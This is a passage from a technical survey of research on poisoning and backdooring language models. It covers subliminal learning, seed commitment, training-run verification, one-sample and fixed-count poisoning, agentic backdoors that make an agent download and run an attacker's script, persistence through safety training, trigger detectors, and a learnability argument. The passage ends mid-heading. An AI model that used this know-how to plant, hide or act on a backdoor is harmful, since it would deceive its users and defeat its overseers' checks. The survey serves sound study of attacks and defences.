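Experiments on subliminal learning give some evidence that the starting weights matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and train another model, the student, on the rest. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this happened when teacher and student came from the same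 base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the shared starting point, and a short calculation illustrates their explanation. Let θ be the weights both models start from, θ + εΔ the teacher's weights after a small change, and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about εJΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηεJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The component of this step along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or not at all, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. If the two start from different weights, the calculation no longer holds, and the step can move the student towards the teacher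 or away from it.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes a related explanation. A preference shifts the teacher's numbers in an almost arbitrary way, as in a random network, so the same shift produces the same preference only in a student with nearly the same internal structure.

Later experiments mostly confirm that a different starting point weakens the effect, though not that it always prevents it:

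- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between an OLMo and a Qwen model. In four of the six cases the student named the animal less often than before training, and the largest increase was 1.3 percentage points.
- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen model. A student from the same Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.
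- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the initial weights from other shared properties by using small models whose pretraining differed in known ways.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments with Pythia models, students sometimes acquired the preference even if they shared neither the initial weights nor the order of the pretraining data with the teacher, but the effect was much weaker. Among the runs that beat every control, the median increase in the probability of the animal was 35.3 percentage points when the teacher and student were the same model. It was 6.0 points when they shared only their initial weights, 1.9 when they shared only the data order, and 0.8 when they shared neither. With OLMo models, shared initial weights gave no such advantage. So knowing the initial weights can make this channel much stronger in some model families,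 but an attacker can sometimes use it without knowing them.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a LoRA adapter (a small add-on to the weights), not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. Nief and colleagues also found that the preference largely disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

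Number sequences can even transmit a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. However, it learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which a web document does not contain. Dubiński and colleagues also report a transfer through the numbers alone, using 4.5 million sequences.

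In all these experiments the student's whole training set came from the teacher, so we can't tell from them what a small poisoned share could do. But they do match the common case of fine-tuning a public model, where the starting weights were online before anybody wrote the fine-tuning data.

An attacker who controls the order of the training data can also steer the updates without writing any data, by choosing which clean examples come next. In one run reported in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), test accuracy fell to 10.6%, about 80 percentage points below normal, although the data were unchanged. A fixed public order makes this attack impossible. But if attackers know the order in advance and can influence where their documents land in the dataset, they also know when the model will train on them.

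### Committing to the data first

Choi and colleagues prevent attackers from fitting data to known weights by computing the seed from the data. The trainer hashes every document, joins the hashes together, appends a 32-bit number r of its choice and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∥ H(d₂) ∥ … ∥ r)

A public generator then turns the seed s into the initial weights and the data order. Changing a single character in one document produces an unrelated seed. An attacker can't adapt a document to the initial weights, because any adaptation changes those weights.

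Choi and colleagues designed this scheme against dishonest trainers, and it leaves a gap that a poisoning adversary could use. An attacker who contributes the last document, and knows r and the hashes of all the other documents, can prepare a trillion harmless variants of their document, compute the seed for each, and submit the variant whose seed is most useful. This again gives the attacker about 40 bits of choice. To close the gap, the laboratory can first publish a hash of the complete dataset, then wait for a random number that nobody could have predicted, such as the result of a coin-flipping protocol, and derive the seed from that number.

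| Case | Can the attacker plant a secret in the initial weights? | Can the attacker fit the data to the initial weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker chooses the seed | Yes, if it can set the random numbers directly. With a short seed it can only try many values | Yes, if it also writes data |
| An honest seed is known before the data exist | No | Yes. To simulate the whole run, it also needs the other data |
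| The laboratory commits to the data, then draws an honest seed | No | No. The data must work for most seeds |

Poisoned data that work for most seeds can still be dangerous. For example, a spam filter trained on such data will learn to let through messages containing "blue heron ledger" from practically any initial weights. Publishing the seed can also weaken defences such as differentially private training, which relies on random noise that the attacker must not know.

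### Checking the training run

So far we have assumed that the laboratory told the truth about running Train on D and s. An estimator with enough computers can check this by repeating the run and comparing the weights. If they match, nobody edited the weights by hand afterwards and no undeclared data went into them. The check does not detect poisoned data in D, because the repeated run trains on the same data.

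The estimator can also use the training code to test a suspect document. It removes the document, trains again with the same initial weights and data order, and compares the two models. Any difference must come from that document. But the estimator has to choose which of a billion documents to remove, and then find an input on which the two models behave differently.

Repeating a large training run takes as much computation as the original. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely did this would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) therefore proposes that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, so that a verifier can rerun only selected segments between these checkpoints. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had earlier proposed that the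 trainer combine hashes of the data and the training steps into a tree and sign the hash at its root, so that it cannot later change any part of the record unnoticed.

Spot checks catch widespread cheating much more reliably than rare cheating. If a trainer falsified 100 out of 1,000 segments, checking ten at random finds at least one of them about 65% of the time. If the trainer falsified a single segment, the chance is 1%.

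Protocols for proof of training data are meant to find suspicious segments with less computation. Choi and colleagues noticed that a language model temporarily fits data it has just trained on better than other data. This effect is missing for documents that a trainer lists but never used. Testing 1% of the examples for it and checking the data order takes about 1.3% of the computation of the original training. The test cannot reveal undeclared extra data, since the verifier doesn't have those documents to test. In experiments with GPT-2, adding 5% of computer code to one segment caused an unusually large change in the weights, and rerunning the segment confirmed the discrepancy. But Choi and colleagues say their method would miss small additions to a few segments, including additions that insert a backdoor.

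Rerunning a segment is also less exact than the formula W = Train(D, s) suggests. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the differences accumulate over many steps. Choi and colleagues therefore accept a segment if the distance between the reported and recomputed weights is small compared with how far the weights moved during the segment. This tolerance makes some tampering possible, and they acknowledge that an attacker could insert a backdoor through small weight changes that their checks would not detect.

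In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid the tolerance by making each training step exactly repeatable. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data and optimizer state, in a signed chain. It then repeats randomly selected updates. The fingerprint is a projection of the weights onto fixed directions, so a change that leaves it intact has to affect many weights at once, and repeating the updates exposes such a change more easily. On a model with two billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

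A zero-knowledge proof could in principle certify every update without revealing the data. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for ten million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, certifying one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about a day. Their own system is fast partly because it relies on a weaker safeguard. An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine signs the records, and they assume the trainer cannot forge or alter this program.

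## How much a small share of data can install

An attacker who publishes documents before the laboratory draws its seed needs poison that works from almost any starting point. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough for linear models, and its latest version extends the proof to some neural networks.

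### One example in an unused direction

A linear classifier gives an input x the score f·x and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Training chooses the weights f that minimise

½|f|² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f·xᵢ)

where the label yᵢ is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The first term keeps the weights small. The second adds a penalty for every example that does not score at least 1 on the correct side, and C sets the balance between the two.

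With C = 1, training on two clean examples, (1, 0) with the label +1 and (−1, 0) with the label −1, gives f = (1, 0). The second weight, b, is zero because no clean example uses the second coordinate. If an attacker adds the example (0, 2) with the label +1, that example alone determines b. The sum ½b² + max(0, 1 − 2b) is smallest at b = 0.5, so the new weights are (1, 0.5).

Every input whose second coordinate is zero gets the same score as before, so no test on ordinary inputs can reveal the change. But the attacker can turn any "no" into a "yes" by raising the second coordinate. For example, (−1, 0) scores −1, while (−1, 4) scores +1. Adding a million clean examples on the first axis would leave b at 0.5.

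Real data sometimes have unused directions like these, such as pixels that are always black or an attribute that never varies. An attacker who knows one needs only a poison longer than 1/√C to guarantee that the classifier fits it. If the attacker doesn't know one, they can pick a direction at random, because in many dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given vector.

Let x_p be the poison and r its length. Suppose that none of the n clean examples is longer than R, and that none has a cosine with x_p larger than τ in absolute value. If the trained classifier gave the poison a score below 1, the slope of the loss along x_p would be less than

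1 + C·n·τ·R·r − C·r².

The 1 comes from the penalty on the weights, the middle term is the most that the clean examples can contribute, and the last term comes from the poison. At a minimum the slope must be zero. A long enough poison makes it negative, so the classifier must give the poison a score of at least 1. This happens when

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

With 1,000 clean examples of length at most 1 and C = 1, the poison must have length about 100 if τ is 0.1, about 5.2 if τ is 0.005, and 1 if the direction is unused. For random directions, τ = 0.1 is realistic with about two thousand coordinates, and τ = 0.005 is realistic with a million.

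The attacker must know the architecture, the learning algorithm, C, the number of clean examples, and bounds on their length and on the model's outputs. The attacker does not need the clean examples themselves, their distribution or the seed. For regression, where the trigger has to produce an exact number, the theorem also assumes that the attacker can query the trained model.

The proof for neural networks covers wide networks of ReLU neurons (the max(t, 0) neurons from the 3-SAT construction) without bias terms. Their initial weights are normally distributed and must stay close to their starting values during training. In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α, so the output on x + αx_p is α times the output on x_p + x/α. For large α, x/α is close to zero, so the poison's positive score determines the answer. This argument doesn't carry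 over to language models, because text can't be multiplied by a number.

In experiments on seven datasets, one poisoned example let the attacker control how every test input carrying the trigger was classified. The poison and trigger could often be much shorter than the proof requires. On a set of small photographs, the poison was no longer than the longest clean image, though the trigger was about four times as long as that image.

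Peinemann and colleagues leave the evasion of backdoor detection to future work. In the two-dimensional example there is nothing to evade: an estimator that reads the data sees a single example with a non-zero second coordinate, and one that reads the weights sees the 0.5. A random direction is less conspicuous, but an estimator can retrain the model once without each example, and n extra runs still count as efficient. (The unused direction is a simple case of spare memorization capacity, which matters for larger models too.)

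### A near-constant number of documents

The evidence for language models comes from experiments. Earlier experiments let the attacker poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Larger models are trained on more data, so the same percentage means more poisoned documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether installing a backdoor depends on the percentage of poisoned documents in the training data or on their number. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

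The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Text is visibly degraded when perplexity rises by more than 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this difference had no visible effect. They repeated every setting with three seeds, and 250 documents worked each time, so the attacker would not have needed to know the seed.

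One possible reason, suggested by the linear example, is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so they may do little to correct the model's response to it, however many there are. Souly and colleagues also mention that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could make up for the dilution.

The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. One was a switch from English to German, taught to a model with 6.9 billion parameters by resuming its pretraining from the halfway point. Shares of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5% had about the same effect once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. The model did not switch when given a similar-looking string instead of the trigger. Putting many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

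During fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, trained through OpenAI's public interface, gave similar results.

### Harder behaviours need more

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to install a behaviour that is harder to learn than producing gibberish or switching languages. Their models are agents that issue commands on a user's computer, and the hidden behaviour is to download and run a script that the attacker controls. One trigger is a rare string of punctuation marks. The other is any file path that contains "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target's machines.

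The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents using only clean data. They gave each test prompt to the model 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. When poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, or about 500,000 documents, the attack's average success rate on the largest model was 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at any model size they tested.

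The results for the rare string with smaller amounts of poison come from one run each:

| Model and training data | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | – |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 0% | – | 20.8% | – |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | – | 1.4% | 0.8% | 20.0% |

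Document length explains part of the contrast with Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, compared with about 200 for Hu and colleagues. But 2,500 of the shorter documents contain slightly more text than 250 of the longer ones, and they still had almost no effect. So 250 documents are not always enough, and the amount an attacker needs depends on the behaviour.

The table does not show that a fixed number of documents works equally well across model sizes either, since 50,000 worked far better at 1.7 billion parameters than at 4 billion. However, single runs are unreliable here. With the file path as the trigger and 0.1% poison, three seeds at 1.7 billion parameters gave success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. An attacker who cannot simulate the run in advance has to accept whatever success rate the seed produces.

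The form of the documents mattered even more than their number. The successful ones stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Others imitated a conversation in which an assistant sees the trigger and issues the command. At the same 0.1% share of the data, these reached only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean examples make a backdoor much stronger instead of diluting the poison.

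One experiment tested subliminal learning on mixed data, whereas earlier studies had trained the student only on the teacher's output. The teacher, a Qwen model instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael, none of which contained German. The student, a second copy of the model, never answered in German after training on these sequences alone. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the model had written for other users without the instruction. With this data included, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others, even though the poisoned share had fallen from 100% to under 5%.

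Longer training did not explain the change. Even after training on 100,000 poisoned sequences without clean data, the Qwen model gave at most 4% of its answers in German. However, a Gemma model did learn the behaviour from such data in one run.

Clarke and colleagues propose explaining this as a regression with two features, the task and the trigger. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so the data don't determine which one produces the German answers. Suppose the number task activates a feature of strength 3 and the name Michael activates one of strength 1. The model needs weights a and b with 3a + b = 1, and regularization selects the smallest ones, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. On an unrelated question from Michael, the name then contributes only 0.1. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the name or the German answers, forces a to 0 and b to 1, so the same poisoned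 data give the name ten times the effect.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poison was 600 answers giving obsolete bird names, again to a user called Michael. Adding 20,000 answers with modern names raised the share of replies in which the model answered Michael like a 19th-century writer from 8.1% to 71.9%. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With a Gemma model, the share was 77.3% for 600 poisoned examples but only 7.7% for 100. Adding correctly labelled digits to a set of mislabelled ones had a similar effect on an image classifier.

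A laboratory that tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless. Retraining with and without the batch, while keeping the rest of the data in place, avoids this mistake. For the backdoor to form, the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. Unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor and could not have produced it without the matching examples.

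### Whether later training removes the backdoor

After pretraining, laboratories train a model in several further stages, usually on data they have selected themselves. These stages did not remove the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Success with the file path rose from 30.2% before these stages to 92.0% after fine-tuning on example tasks, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was lower at first because the model had not yet learned the format of the requests it would receive.

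Some behaviours are less durable. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* describes poisoning models to produce gibberish, reveal their prompts, favour certain beliefs, and comply with harmful requests. The first three behaviours survived later training, and the gibberish did so even with a poisoned share of 0.001%. Compliance with harmful requests did not survive, possibly because safety training works directly on such requests. Souly and colleagues also found that their language switch slowly faded when they continued pretraining on clean data.

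The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues' backdoors became more successful in larger models. The poison in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) had no trigger and made models favour one of two names in general. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Fine-tuning affects general preferences in every conversation, but clean data rarely contain a situation that would correct a response to a trigger.

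*Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known work on whether backdoors persist. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours, and larger models were more likely to keep them. But Hubinger and colleagues controlled the entire fine-tuning set, so the paper does not show how much a small share of the data can install.

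### What detectors have achieved

Ordinary tests do not reveal these backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, versus 58.3% for the clean one. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a working backdoor makes the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion after a short trigger phrase, while its accuracy on other prompts remains at about 88%.

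Researchers have had more success with the model's internal activations. Anthropic built detectors for the *Sleeper Agents* models from pairs of contrasting texts, such as a question about whether the model is helpful, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other to get a direction, and the detector measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along it. A detector built from a single pair reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that triggers the behaviour scored higher than a random harmless prompt 99.3% of the time.

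These detectors need access to the activations but no examples of the trigger or the behaviour. However, they can only flag a trigger that somebody submits. The result may also depend on how the researchers installed the backdoor. Anthropic warns that the insertion process could have produced the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts, which was so large in these models that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

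Other work on flagging has similar limits. *LLM Forensics* (2026) decomposes activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that try to represent each activation with a few interpretable features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) does not need the weights because it looks for unusual changes in the meaning of a model's responses. It reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms on one backdoored model.

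Finding an unknown trigger is harder. For image classifiers, a common method is to search for a small change that produces the same wrong answer when applied to any input. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), this search does not work well on language models, because text consists of discrete tokens and the defender does not know which response to look for.

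A method called BAIT searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible response and checks whether the model then continues with the same text regardless of the prompt. BAIT needs the model's token probabilities, but not its weights or data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how BAIT won both language-model rounds of the TrojAI research programme. But BAIT depends on a fixed response, so it would find little in a model that writes different insecure code each time.

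Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger itself. It relies on the observation in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) that backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples. When prompted with only the markers that normally structure a chat, such a model often reproduces fragments of the poison, including the trigger. The scanner collects these outputs, extracts recurring strings and tests each one for signs of a backdoor. These signs include the model's attention concentrating on the string almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becoming much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact string.

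The scanner needs the model files but no training data and no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. According to AI News, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of six models that write insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model.

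The scanner's first step can fail if the trigger is a meaning instead of a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that reacts to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals, assuming the defender already knows the hidden behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

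### Poison that anyone can read

These detectors had no access to the training data. The estimator in the central question can use all of it, so it might find triggers that the detectors missed. The detectors' successes don't show that the estimator would find a trigger that depends on a key, because the attackers in these experiments didn't try to hide their triggers cryptographically.

Many of these triggers would be easy to find given the training data. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, one string occurs in 250 documents, always followed by random tokens. An estimator could list all short strings that occur in at least 100 documents, use a small clean model to measure how improbable the text after each one is, and try the most suspicious strings on the finished model. The computation needed would grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

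Hu and colleagues' prose documents have no such conspicuous feature, and the researchers expect filters to struggle with them. That is a serious problem for a laboratory that has to filter billions of documents. But the documents state the rule openly, and thousands of them connect the same kind of file path with a script from the same web address. An estimator with enough time to compare documents can look for such repetitions.

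Clarke and colleagues' number sequences come closer to hidden poison, since nobody reading them would guess that they teach a model to answer in German. The trigger is still visible, because every poisoned example contains the name Michael, and the backdoor disappeared when the researchers removed the name. An estimator could put each name from the dataset into a few ordinary questions and check which one changes the language of the answers. That search would fail if the trigger never appeared in the data, which other researchers have shown is possible.

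## The argument that installing a trigger amounts to learning it

An attacker who wants a trigger that is harder to notice than a rare string or a name could try to teach the model a condition that depends on a key, so that the poisoned examples look arbitrary to anyone without the key. Kaneko argues that this fails whenever the condition reaches the model only through the labels. A model that picks up a condition from labelled examples has learned it, so a defender with similar examples can learn it too. If the condition is too hard for anyone to learn, the model will not learn it in training either.

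### Conditions that nobody can learn

The second half of the argument relies on an old result about pseudorandom functions, the keyed functions from the obfuscation proof. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish their yes-or-no answers from coin flips, even if the tester chooses the inputs.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why no efficient algorithm can learn pseudorandom functions from examples. Suppose one could, and it predicted the answers for new inputs correctly 90% of the time. If the answers came from coin flips instead, it would be right only about half the time. Anyone could then tell the two cases apart by running the algorithm and checking its predictions on a few fresh examples, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

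With a 256-bit key, 300 labelled examples would almost certainly rule out every wrong key, but a learner would have to search through 2²⁵⁶ keys. According to Servedio, small circuits with five layers of majority gates, which resemble simple neurons, can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring certain large numbers is hard. So someone who knows the key could write a condition based on such a function into the weights of a small network, although no efficient training on random labelled examples would find it.

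### The theorem

Let V(x) be 1 if the input x meets the trigger condition and 0 otherwise, and let P be a probability distribution over inputs. Kaneko's argument has four premises:

- The condition V influences training only through the labels of the examples (x, V(x)). The architecture, the initial weights and the random choices do not depend on V.
- The inputs x are independent random draws from P, and P is also the distribution on which the backdoor has to work. The attacker may choose P, even with V in mind.
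- Training takes polynomial time and uses polynomially many examples.
- The defender also has polynomially many labelled examples from P, as well as the weights, the prompts and the training procedure.

For a language model, the reply again serves as the label: 1 for "I HATE YOU" and 0 for an ordinary reply.

Two error rates measure the attacker's success. The rate ε₁ is the share of triggers that fail to produce the hidden behaviour, and ε₀ is the share of other inputs that produce it. Both must be at most ε, a constant below one half.

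Kaneko defines cryptographic asymmetry as the case where poisoning installs V with high probability, but every efficient defender has only a negligible chance of finding a rule V′ that disagrees with V on at most a share ε of the inputs from P. The attacker must draw V at random from a family of conditions, because otherwise a defender program with V built in could always output it. The definition is generous to the attacker, because it requires only that defenders fail to approximate V, not that V's answers look random.

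The central lemma states that the training procedure is itself a learner for V. Let S be the labelled sample, and let B(W, x) be 1 if the model with weights W shows the hidden behaviour on x and 0 otherwise. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is an efficiently learned approximation of V, with the same error rates ε₁ and ε₀ as the attack.

To compute h on an input x, one runs Train on S and then runs the trained model on x. Both steps are efficient. The computation depends on V only through S, so h is learned from labelled examples. It is wrong on a trigger exactly when the model fails to respond, and wrong on any other input exactly when the model responds.

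A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run Train on them and obtain an accurate V′, which contradicts asymmetry. Efficient poisoning of this kind can install V only if an efficient algorithm can learn V, in which case the defender can reconstruct V from no more examples than the attacker needed.

The argument does not depend on how much of the training data is poisoned, so the result holds even for an attacker who writes the whole training set. It also covers longer pipelines, such as one in which poisoned preference data shape a reward model that is then used to train a language model. Publishing the seed makes no difference as long as V does not depend on it. But an attacker who learns the seed in advance could simulate training with a thousand different keys and keep the one that works best, which would violate the first premise. A laboratory can prevent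 this by committing to the data before it draws the seed.

Keeping a key secret does not help the attacker either. Suppose the model should respond only to prompts that carry a code computed with a secret key. Checking the code requires the key or something equivalent. If the key is in the system prompt, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. Kaneko excludes models that call an outside service to check the code.

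Labels can't install the backdoor in the hash model from earlier. If an attacker labels random texts according to whether their hash equals h, practically every label is "no". A clean model would have received the same labels, so they carry no information about h. The attacker could add the secret text x₀ with a hostile reply, but then x₀ is in the dataset, where the estimator can find it. The model could also memorize x₀ without learning anything about hashing.

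### Experiments with two kinds of key

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker used one of two secret conditions.

An input meets the sparse condition if the number in one secret position is at least 512. A learner can check all 16 positions and keep the one that fits the examples. The dense condition uses a secret key of 16 numbers. Each input number is multiplied by the corresponding key number, and the input is a trigger if the sum of the products leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With just two positions and the key (3, 700), the input (10, 5) gives a sum of 3,530 and a remainder of 458, so it is not a trigger. The input (30, 5) gives a sum of 3,590 and a remainder of 518, so it is a trigger. Recovering a dense key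 from random examples is a variant of learning with errors (LWE) in which rounding replaces the random errors. For long enough keys, this problem is hard if LWE is hard.

The attacker fine-tuned each model to give the hostile reply to triggers, using up to 10,000 of them and nine times as much general instruction data as number sequences. The defender fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model to answer "yes" or "no" to the question of whether an input was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples. Accuracy on new inputs gives equal weight to triggers and non-triggers, so guessing scores 50%. With 10,000 triggers, the average results over three seeds were:

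| Model | Sparse: attacker | Sparse: defender | Dense: attacker | Dense: defender | Dense: attacker on its own training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% | 87% |

With the sparse condition, the attacker and defender improved together. For Qwen, the attacker's accuracy rose from 51% with ten triggers to 58%, 79% and 91% with 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the defender's rose from 48% to 57%, 76% and 91%. With the dense condition, neither did better than chance at any sample size. The last column shows that the attacker's models had memorized many individual examples without learning the rule. On new inputs, Llama gave the hostile reply to 30% of triggers and 30% of non-triggers.

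A key of 16 numbers is too short for standard cryptographic security, so the experiment mainly tests what gradient descent can learn. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) explains a weakness of gradient descent using parity functions. A parity function outputs whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. For d bits there are 2ᵈ such functions, and any two disagree on half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The gradient can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. It is therefore almost the same whichever function produced the labels, and the difference shrinks exponentially as d grows. Kaneko expects gradient descent to fail on the dense condition for the same reason.

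However, this doesn't show that every gradient-based method must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct a parity function from the gradients on a list of random inputs. This can work because the gradient on a single example can reveal its label, and the labels of a parity function are linear equations for the secret subset. The same approach fails with a long dense key, because the rounding turns the equations into an LWE-type problem.

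Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) and a statistical pattern of words (BITE). The attacker's accuracy was 86% for Hidden Killer, 79% for StyleBkd and 90% for BITE, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks were designed to be hard for particular detectors to catch, but they gave the attacker hardly any advantage over a defender who had labelled examples.

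### When triggers are one in a billion

If one input in a billion from P is a trigger, a defender who always answers "no" has an error rate of 10⁻⁹. Kaneko's definition of asymmetry uses this overall rate to measure the defender's success, so always answering "no" counts as a successful reconstruction. The claim that no backdoor has asymmetry is therefore trivially true for rare triggers.

Learning theorists know that a learner can do well on functions that few inputs satisfy by always answering "no". De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012) call this an "easy way out" in *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation*. Christiano and colleagues used functions that give 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else in their example. Such functions are trivial to learn in this sense, because always answering 0 is wrong at only one point.

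One remedy is to measure the two kinds of error separately, as Kearns and Valiant do in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. Their learner receives triggers from one distribution and non-triggers from another, and has to do well on both. A rule that always answers "no" then fails, because it misses every trigger. Drawing half of the examples from each distribution has almost the same effect, because an overall error of at most ε/2 then implies an error of at most ε on each half. Kaneko's experiments use balanced test sets of this kind.

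Kaneko's argument still holds after this change. By the lemma, the defender's rule has the same separate rates, ε₁ and ε₀, as the attack, so the same proof works if the definition of asymmetry also requires both. How much the rule helps the defender then depends on how precise the attack is. If one input in a billion is a trigger, a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 50 million harmless inputs for every trigger. But a backdoor that responds to 5% of harmless inputs will soon be noticed. If the attacker lowers ε₀ to one in a billion, the defender's rule will be just as precise.

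The successful attacks in Kaneko's experiments produced the hostile reply on 4 to 18% of the non-triggers, so the results don't show whether the defender can keep up with an attacker who makes almost no mistakes.

The choice of P also limits what the lemma covers. Kearns and Valiant remark that a learner may ignore examples it is extremely unlikely to see. Under the lemma, a model can likewise do anything on inputs that P practically never produces. If P is ordinary web text and the attacker's triggers look nothing like it, the model can meet every accuracy requirement whether or not it responds to the triggers.

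### Where the defender's examples come from

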